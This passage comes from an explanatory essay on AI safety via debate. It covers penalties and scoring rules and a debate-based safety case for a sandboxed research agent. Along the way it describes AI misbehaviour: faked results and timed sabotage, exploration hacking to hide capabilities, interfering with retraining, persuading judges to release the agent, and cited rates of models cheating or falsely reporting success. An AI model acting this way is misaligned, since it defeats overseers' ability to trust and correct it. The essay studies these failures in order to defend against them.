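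These experiments also provide little evidence about the kind of debate the theory relies on, in which the debaters narrow the dispute to one step. In most of them, the debaters make speeches about the whole answer. Anthropic deliberately chose this approach for the design in its fall 2023 debate update, where the debate is a single conversation and the judge considers all of it instead of focusing on one decisive point. Anthropic expected this to make debates less brittle, since one bad verdict on a detail wouldn't decide everything. However, it also makes some questions extremely hard to resolve, and may make others impossible.

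## Is it enough to settle most questions?

Suppose an engineering firm has 1,000 questions about the safety of its bridges. One debate system settles 700 of them correctly and reports that it couldn't settle the other 300. A second system gives a verdict on every question and is right 990 times, but nothing distinguishes the ten wrong verdicts from the rest. If each unsettled question takes the firm a day of extra work, the first system adds 300 days of work, while the second leaves ten undetected errors. The first is therefore better if an undetected error is worse than 30 days of extra work, as an unsafe bridge certainly would be.

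Whether settling most questions is enough therefore depends on what happens to the rest. Irving and colleagues wrote in 2018 that "honest ignorance is fine; successful lies could be disastrous." They wanted debaters to be able to win by arguing that a question can't be settled. The judge has to demand a good argument for this, because a debater who could win just by saying "nobody knows" would say it about every question.

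### "This game will go on too long"

Sometimes the debaters can show that a debate is too short by holding it. Suppose they have 100 moves to settle who wins a board game of no fixed length. Alice says that the game will take more than 100 moves. They play, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to delay. If Bob wins within 100 moves, the debate was long enough. Otherwise, Alice has shown that it was too short.

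Professional games of Go rarely last more than 400 moves, though people have constructed artificial ones with more than $10^{47}$. The existence of these very long games isn't enough for Alice, because they don't matter if a good player can avoid them.

Irving and colleagues illustrate this with two small games. Max wants a high final score and Min wants a low one. The question is whether the score will be 4 or less if both play perfectly. Some lines of play last three moves, but the debaters can play only two.

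- In the first game, Min can always steer towards a 4 or a 2 within two moves. This proves that the answer is yes, so Max can't plead ignorance.
- In the second game, Max moves to a position where Min can either end the game at 10 or let it continue. Since 10 is too high, Min lets it continue, and the debate runs out of moves. The true score is 5, so the answer is no, but two moves can show only that the answer depends on the third.

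A verdict of "unsettled" still depends on good play. If Bob overlooks a win in 30 moves, Alice can claim not to know the answer to an easy question. Irving and colleagues also point out that developers can measure only half of this problem. They would notice if debaters pleaded ignorance so often that debate became useless, but they might not notice if Alice answered confidently when she should have admitted ignorance and Bob couldn't convince the judge of this.

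By default, AI systems don't reliably admit when they can't do a task. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites tests of two models from earlier in the year on coding tasks. On impossible tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29 percent of samples. Debate training would have to correct this behavior.

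### Paying to continue

A dishonest debater who can't win may settle for a draw. They can force one with an obfuscated argument, because neither side can find the flaw, or more easily by making the debate go in circles. Barnes and Christiano ran into this second problem with rules that picked a debater at random to choose the next point of dispute. The dishonest debater could ask the same question whenever they were picked, so the debate might never reach a statement the judge could assess.

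They fixed this by adding a small score penalty for each further round. After every round, both debaters say whether they would accept the penalty to continue. If neither would, the debate ends. If only one would, that debater chooses the next point. If both would, one of them, picked at random, chooses it.

Suppose a debater earns 1 point for a win and loses 0.01 points for each further round. Repeating a question 100 times then loses the debater as much as a win earns, while a debater who can expose a lie in three rounds loses only 0.03 points. Under this rule, an answer supported only by a circular or endless argument does no better than an answer with no support.

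But the payments don't help a debater who can't find the flaw. If one step in a million is false and Bob would need 20 rounds to reach a single step, he would give up 0.2 points for a one-in-a-million chance of finding the false one. He would sensibly refuse, so the debate would end with the lie unrefuted.

### Rewards for accuracy

Counting only wins also encourages overconfidence, as in the earlier example of the 99.99 percent claim. Barnes and Christiano's logarithmic score removes that incentive for any claim. If a claim's true probability is $p$ and a debater states $q$, the debater's average score is

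$$p\log q+(1-p)\log(1-q),$$

which is highest when $q=p$.

Debate also needed a rule for claims that depend on each other. Suppose Alice supports a false conclusion with claims A and B, and Bob knows that one of them is false but not which. If he gives each a 50 percent chance of being true, a judge who treats them as independent will think there is a 25 percent chance that both are true. Bob knows that this chance is zero. Under the new rule, he gives A a 50 percent chance, then judges B on the assumption that A is true. He therefore gives B no chance, which makes the combined chance zero.

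Irving and colleagues had noticed a related problem with win-or-lose verdicts. A Go player who is behind may start a large fight that lowers their expected score but raises their chance of winning. A debater could gamble on a misleading claim in the same way. Suppose the judge gives scores from −1 to 1, and Alice is heading for −0.2. A misleading claim has a 30 percent chance of raising her score to 0.5, and otherwise lowers it to −0.8. If only wins count, the claim raises her chance of winning from zero to 30 percent. With graded scores, it lowers her expected score from −0.2 to −0.41, so she should leave it out. But the judge then has to decide how well each side did, which is harder than naming a winner.

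### Errors a company can afford

None of these repairs eliminates confident wrong verdicts, and experiments so far have produced many. Debate could still be useful as a training signal if single errors do little harm. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show. A safety case is a document that gives the reasons and evidence for believing that a system won't cause serious harm where people use it.

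In their example, an AI company has an agent do AI research in a datacentre with no outside connection. The agent works for about 12 hours and sends back something like a research paper, and then the company resets the datacentre. The main danger they examine is sabotage, such as faked results. The argument has four parts:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to their best possible play.
2. Debaters who play this well give wrong answers at most a small fraction $\varepsilon'$ of the time.
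3. Further training while the agent is in use keeps its error rate below a slightly higher limit, $\varepsilon$.
4. An agent with that error rate can't do unacceptable harm.

This argument still holds if judges make random mistakes, because those should average out over training. But if their mistakes are systematic, the agent learns which falsehoods judges will accept.

The stakes are low if the agent can do only limited damage before the company retrains it. Suppose one decision can cost at most $R$, the company retrains the agent every $k$ decisions, and the agent makes $T$ decisions in all. Buhl and colleagues suggest that the total loss, compared with a perfectly aligned system, might be at most a constant multiple of

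$$Rk\sqrt{T}+R\varepsilon' T.$$

The first term is the loss incurred in correcting mistakes through retraining, and it becomes small per decision as $T$ grows. The second is the loss from errors that debate fails to catch, and it stays the same per decision however long training continues.

Buhl and colleagues expect prover-estimator debate to return no answer when a question has no stable argument. Leaving these questions unsettled makes the agent less useful but not less safe.

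The argument also requires the debaters to try hard in training. A model might avoid a strong counterargument to keep people from learning of it, or to keep training from reinforcing its use. This is called exploration hacking. One proposed test is to keep training Bob while leaving Alice unchanged. If her reward doesn't fall much, she probably wasn't relying on Bob to hold back. Buhl and colleagues list several such ideas but say nobody yet knows how to get a robust guarantee.

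### Ten errors in one night

A low average error rate is less reassuring if the agent can choose when to make its errors. Suppose each 12-hour run involves 1,000 actions, 0.1 percent of actions are bad, and sabotage takes ten bad actions in the same run. The agent averages one bad action per run. If bad actions occur independently, about one run in nine million will contain ten or more. But an agent with the same error rate could take ten bad actions in every tenth run and none in the others, and it would then succeed at sabotage in one run out of ten.

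For $n$ actions per run and sabotage that takes $Z$ bad ones, the average alone guarantees only that

$$\Pr[\text{at least } Z \text{ bad actions in a run}]\le \frac{n\varepsilon}{Z},$$

which is one in ten here. The safety case therefore needs the limit on errors to hold within each run, not just across many runs. Buhl and colleagues do assume that every error is as harmful as possible. They also rely on resets to stop the agent from coordinating across runs, though they acknowledge that copies of the same system might manage this without communicating.

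As another safeguard, the company would debate the finished paper several times and use it only if it passed every time. If a false paper had an independent 10 percent chance of passing each debate, it would pass three in a row only about once in 1,000 attempts. But if it relied on a mistake that judges always make, it would pass all three.

The question-by-question guarantee of Li and colleagues deals with part of this problem, because an agent can't save its lies for a few questions on which Bob is bound to miss them. But the guarantee assumes that human verdicts are correct, so it doesn't protect against lies about anything people reliably get wrong.

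### When one mistake is too many

If a single action could cause a catastrophe, the fourth part of the safety case fails. The third fails too, because retraining the agent after the catastrophe would be too late. A system could behave honestly throughout training and then lie on the one occasion when it matters most.

Buhl and colleagues suggest debating many candidate actions before the agent carries out any of them, which they expect to help but not to solve the problem. They also hope that people make fewer mistakes when the consequences are worse. They concede that the whole argument is weak with current techniques. So far, it has mainly been used to identify missing research. UK AISI, the British government institute where they work, has built its alignment agenda around sketches like it. Elasky and colleagues present their experiment with weaker judges as a test of one narrow prerequisite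 for such a safety case.

In the comments on *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, one reader argued that ruling out exploration hacking is almost as hard as aligning an AI system in the first place. The system might know a password that people could easily check, but trial and error in training would never lead it to reveal the password. To guarantee that the system was holding nothing back, developers would need a way to make it share anything people could verify.

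Another reader expected the debaters to manipulate the judge into letting them out. Buhl, posting as Marie_DB, agreed that the low-stakes claim was the weakest part. She added that the sketch hadn't emphasized enough the risk that the agent would undermine the set-up, for example by interfering with its own retraining. She was more hopeful that other safeguards could contain this risk for a while, leaving debate to catch subtler sabotage.

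*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases in general for departing from the practice of safety-critical industries. It argues that alignment safety cases tend to justify a system after developers have built it, when a safety case should guide how people manage hazards throughout the system's life.

Errors can also cluster without sabotage. Bowkis and colleagues, who include three of the sketch's four authors, consider AI agents that honestly try to assess whether the next AI system is safe. Suppose the agents write ten papers, each with a 20 percent chance of being misleading. If the errors are independent, all ten papers will mislead only about once in ten million cases. But if the papers share an assumption that has a 5 percent chance of being wrong and would undermine them all, the chance that all ten mislead is at least 5 percent. A debate could find every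 paper sound on its own terms and still miss the faulty assumption. Bowkis and colleagues say no existing debate protocol handles such correlations satisfactorily. In most research, later work can correct an overconfident conclusion, but here the mistake could lead to the release of a dangerous system before anyone corrects it.

### Knowing where to stop

Irving proposed in the comments on the safety case that debate could leave a question unsettled when judges aren't equipped to assess it. He compared such judges to people who knew only Newton's laws, who could still know the range of speeds at which anyone had tested them. A debater could point out that a question fell outside that range, and the judge could accept that it was unsettled without understanding relativity.

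Another commenter doubted that this would work for philosophy, where people can see that a theory fails on some questions but can't say precisely where it holds. Irving was more optimistic, but agreed that the approach limits what people can do with their AI systems. The approach is acceptable only if people can manage without the missing answers. Declining to answer could also be dangerous if a competitor's AI system uses the better theory and gains a decisive advantage.
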